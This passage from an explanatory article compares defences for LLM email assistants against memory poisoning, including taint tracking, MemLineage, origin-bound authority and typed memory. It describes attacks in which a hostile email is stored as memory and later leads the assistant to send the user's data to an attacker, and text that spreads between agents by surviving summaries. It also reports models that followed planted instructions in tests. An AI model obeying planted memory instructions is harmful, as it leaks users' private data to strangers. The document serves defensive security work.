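| Send a reply using a memory from an ordinary session | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

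The rule against storing anything after reading email and the taint-tracking rule both average 71%, but they would frustrate different people. Under the first, the assistant can't save anything the user tells it while they go through the inbox together. Under taint tracking, it can save what the user says, but it can't send even a one-line reply that the user dictates after opening an email.

The last row probably overstates how well taint tracking performs. Piet and colleagues describe that task as reading an email and then replying with something the user said earlier. They expect taint tracking to block it, but the measured score is 100%, and they don't explain why. If the true score were zero, taint tracking's average would fall from 71% to 56%.

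The right choice depends on what people use the assistant for. The researchers weighted the seven tasks for three imagined kinds of user. Under these weights, for Gemini with RAG, taint tracking preserves about 90% of the assistant's usefulness for someone who mainly wants it to remember things, and storing only user messages preserves about 87%. For someone who mainly handles email, the figures are about 72% and 90%. The weights are guesses, because no public dataset shows how people use such assistants.

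Storing only user messages therefore looks like the best compromise for a busy inbox, if the user can accept an assistant that forgets its own suggestions. Even with this restriction, Gemini leaked data in 5% to 10% of cases in these tests.

### Following the taint through two sessions

Taint tracking uses four rules, which a program outside the language model enforces:

1. Every session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or loads a tainted memory.
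2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory gets the session's label at the moment of writing.
4. The program blocks all sending tools while the session is tainted.

Suppose the hostile email arrives on a Monday. The user starts an untainted session and asks the assistant to read the inbox. Reading it taints the session. The memory system then stores the hostile text, and under rule 3, the new memory is also tainted.

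Three weeks later, the user opens a new, untainted session and asks about a tax return. The memory system finds and loads the planted text, so the session becomes tainted before the model can respond. The model follows the planted instruction and tries to send an email. The program blocks the email and returns an error message, but the assistant can still help with the tax return.

If the search hadn't returned the planted text, the session would have stayed untainted and the assistant could have sent email normally, but the instruction to contact the attacker wouldn't have been in its context.

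The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the attack succeeded and the assistant sent the email. By rule 4, the session must have been untainted. But to send the email, the assistant needed the planted instruction in its context. The memory containing that instruction was written after the assistant had read the inbox. By rules 1 to 3, the memory was therefore tainted, and loading it tainted the session. The session can't be both tainted and untainted, so the assistant can't have sent the email.

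Unlike an instruction to ignore suspicious memories, the argument doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is or which model reads it.

### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The proof requires a complete list of the tools that can bring in outside text and the tools that can send data out. In SpAIware, ChatGPT leaked conversations by displaying an image, a channel that no list of email tools would include. If the developer later connects a calendar or a web browser, the program also has to treat these as sources of untrusted text.

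The memory system must also preserve labels when it reorganises its entries. Mem0 compares new facts with old ones and may merge them. If it merged a tainted fact into a new entry during an untainted session, and reading that fact did not taint the session, the new entry would be labelled untainted and the proof would no longer hold. Rule 1 therefore has to cover anything the memory manager reads in the background, not only what the assistant loads to answer a question.

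Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only sending. A false memory could still make the assistant give the user bad financial advice or the wrong phone number for their bank. The user may then act on it, and the program would have no tool call to block. The assistant could also still delete emails or change settings unless the developer added those tools to the blocked list.

The taint can also spread until the rule becomes impractical. The explicit list loads every entry each time, so one tainted entry would stop the assistant from sending email in all later sessions until someone deleted it. Context memory would have the same problem for as long as the history included an earlier reading of the inbox. Even an entry from a harmless email would have this effect, because the program treats all email as untrusted. Piet and colleagues tested each type of task separately, so their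 scores may not reflect this problem over months of use.

### Three ways to block less

Taint tracking blocks a dictated reply because it labels the whole session without recording where the reply's text and recipient came from. More precise provenance could let the assistant send that reply while still blocking the attack. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks which older memories influenced each new one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases what a memory may authorise on the channel it came from, an approach called origin-bound authority. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) combines taint labels with strict limits on the form in which information can enter trusted memory.

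| | What has a label | Does the label survive a summary? | What happens between agents? | When can untrusted information still be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | Each session and memory | Yes | Not covered | For anything except sending |
| MemLineage | Each memory, with links to its sources | Only if the link is strong enough | Messages from agents outside the owner's control count as external | In answers, and alongside an action whose key details come from a trusted source |
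| Origin-bound authority | Each memory, by its original source | Yes | Not covered | In answers, and in actions that two trusted sources or the user confirm |
| Typed memory | Files and other stored state | Free-form summaries can't enter trusted memory | The labels are meant to follow the text | In ordinary work, with limits on high-risk actions |

### MemLineage: following a memory back to its sources

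MemLineage signs each memory, as Srivastava and He proposed, but an assistant would also sign its own summary of a hostile page. MemLineage therefore adds links from each new memory to the older ones that influenced it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the new memory inherits the worst label among its strongly linked sources:

label(new memory) = max label(source), over all sources with weight > τ

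A higher label means less trust, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

The simplest version gives every source in the assistant's context a weight of 1. The label then survives any number of summaries, but it also spreads to memories that have nothing to do with the untrusted source. A more selective version asks a second language model to judge how much each source contributed, and this can lose the label. Suppose the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less. The fifth link then has a weight of

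0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary no longer inherits the untrusted label. MemLineage treats a memory with no strong sources as trusted, so hostile text would be labelled trusted after five rounds of summarising. A lower threshold is safer here, but it marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks where the important details came from. A payment could go ahead if a trusted bill supplied the recipient, even if the assistant's context also contained an untrusted email. If the email supplied a false recipient and the bill contained the right one, MemLineage could also correct the recipient and retry the payment.

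Ouyang and Hou tested this on 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. A rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in the context allowed none of them. Checking the individual details allowed nine and blocked the attacker's values in all 13 cases. However, the tests were scripted, and the researchers had labelled the trusted sources in advance. A real system would need reliable sources of its own, such as a connection to the company's billing software.

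Tests with live models were small. In one workflow without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send an email based on a poisoned summary in 5 of 20 trials. MemLineage stopped it from sending the email in every trial that used the defence.

The main weakness is that the assistant can save a memory without recording its untrusted source. In Ouyang and Hou's own tests, it could later act on such a memory. They offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source, but this setting also blocked a harmless email that the user had directly asked the assistant to remember and send later.

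### Origin-bound authority: two sources or the user's approval

Louck argues that authority shouldn't depend on a link that an attacker may be able to remove. A program labels each memory by the channel it came through, such as the user's own messages, an approved tool or a web page. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material remains untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if its input was.

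The agent can still use untrusted information in its answers. Before it uses that information in a payment, an email or another consequential action, either at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the key detail or the user must approve that specific action. Ten web pages that list the same false bank account don't count as confirmation, because none of them is trusted.

In tests on eight models, agents without a defence carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised their source. With origin-bound authority, no attacks succeeded, and the agents could still complete every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The labels survived when Mem0 rewrote the memories, because the program kept its record of each memory's origin outside Mem0.

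Louck also reproduced the Trojan Hippo attack. Agents without a defence leaked data in 78% of trials. Using a language model to screen memories for hostile content reduced this to 44%, and origin-bound authority stopped every attempt.

A stand-in for lineage tracking did no better than no defence in this test, but this is weak evidence about MemLineage. The stand-in looked for conflicts with trusted records, and the attacker's email address didn't conflict with any. MemLineage would check whether untrusted content had led to the email. In another test, a closer stand-in let through 47% of disguised attacks, partly because it treated summaries as having lost the link to their source. MemLineage's simplest version keeps that link if the source was in the context. Louck's criticism is stronger when MemLineage relies on a language model to judge the links, or when an agent fails to record a source.

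Origin-bound authority can fail when a program labels a source incorrectly, as it might with a prefilled link, because it then applies the rules to the wrong label. Requiring two sources protects against one compromised source, but attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the researcher compromised two independent sources. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks.

The rule also protects only the details the developer treats as important. If these include an email's recipient but not its text, a false memory could still put the wrong bank details into an invoice to a genuine customer. Taint tracking would block that email because it blocks all sending.

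Louck's proof covers less than the test results might suggest. Software checked every possible state of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and a further argument extends the result to larger systems. Like the proof for taint tracking, Louck's proof assumes that the labels are correct and doesn't cover bad advice.

### Typed memory and copies passed between agents

An assistant may also pass a poisoned memory to another agent in a message or a shared file. If it copies only the text, the memory looks like an ordinary note from the assistant, and the second agent cannot trace it to a stranger's email.

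Zha and Wang show that this is a practical problem. In three open-source agent frameworks, they found 31 files and other stores whose contents could return to the model's context. They then made hostile text spread through three successive transfers between different frameworks, without human help after the start. An automated search had found wording that still worked after agents summarised or paraphrased it.

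They describe the danger as a sequence:

untrusted text enters a store → a model reads it → the model takes a high-risk action

Their defence tries to break this sequence in several places. It keeps taint labels on stored content and prevents tainted content from returning to the model as trusted context. It also protects configuration files from changes and limits what an agent can do after it has read outside content. Typed memory adds a controlled way for content to enter trusted memory, but free-form summaries can't use it.

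A typed entry has a fixed form, such as a date or an amount of money, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction to email the user's messages to a stranger. Fixed forms give much less protection against false facts, because an attacker's bank account number fits a field for bank account numbers. An important detail would therefore still need a trusted source, as it does under origin-bound authority.

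Zha and Wang report a proof that their defence stops this kind of spread across any number of agents. It relies on persistent labels and on rules that restrict what agents can do with labelled content, so every agent in the chain would have to preserve the labels and enforce the rules. That could be difficult across products from different companies, and a memory server like the knowledge-graph server has no separate field for a label.

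MemLineage is more cautious and treats messages from agents outside the owner's control as external. This is safe even if the sender removes the label, but it also discards the sender's record of which information was reliable. Agents that share a MemLineage store can avoid that loss because the signature covers both the text and the label, so changing the label invalidates the signature.

### Letting the user release a blocked email

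Each of these rules will sometimes block an email that the user wants to send. The simplest solution is to let the user approve the blocked email, but how often they would have to do this depends on the rule.

A hypothetical assistant sends 20 emails a day, 16 of them in sessions where it has also read the inbox. With taint tracking, the user would have to approve all 16. If the user chose the recipient for ten of those, they would have to approve only the other six under origin-bound authority. Some users may stop reading even six requests a day.

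The number could be higher for someone who mostly answers strangers, because the recipient's address in a reply usually comes from the email itself, which is untrusted. Louck's rule requires approval even for an ordinary reply, unless the user supplies the address or two trusted sources confirm it.

User approval should work better against Trojan Hippo than against a false payment address, because a request to send an email is suspicious when the user has only asked a question about tax. As with a payment, the approval request should show the recipient and where the instruction came from. It should also show the text of the email, because the user may not suspect an address that resembles their own.

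The approval should also cover only one email. In Louck's design, it is tied to the tool, the recipient and any amount of money, and it expires after one use. If the agent changes the recipient after the user has agreed, the approval is no longer valid. The memory behind the email also stays untrusted, so a user who approves one harmless message hasn't approved later messages based on the same memory.

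An email assistant could get the user's approval simply by saving its reply as a draft, which the user would read and send from their normal email program. This would let the assistant do much of the work that taint tracking blocks, as long as it couldn't send the draft itself.
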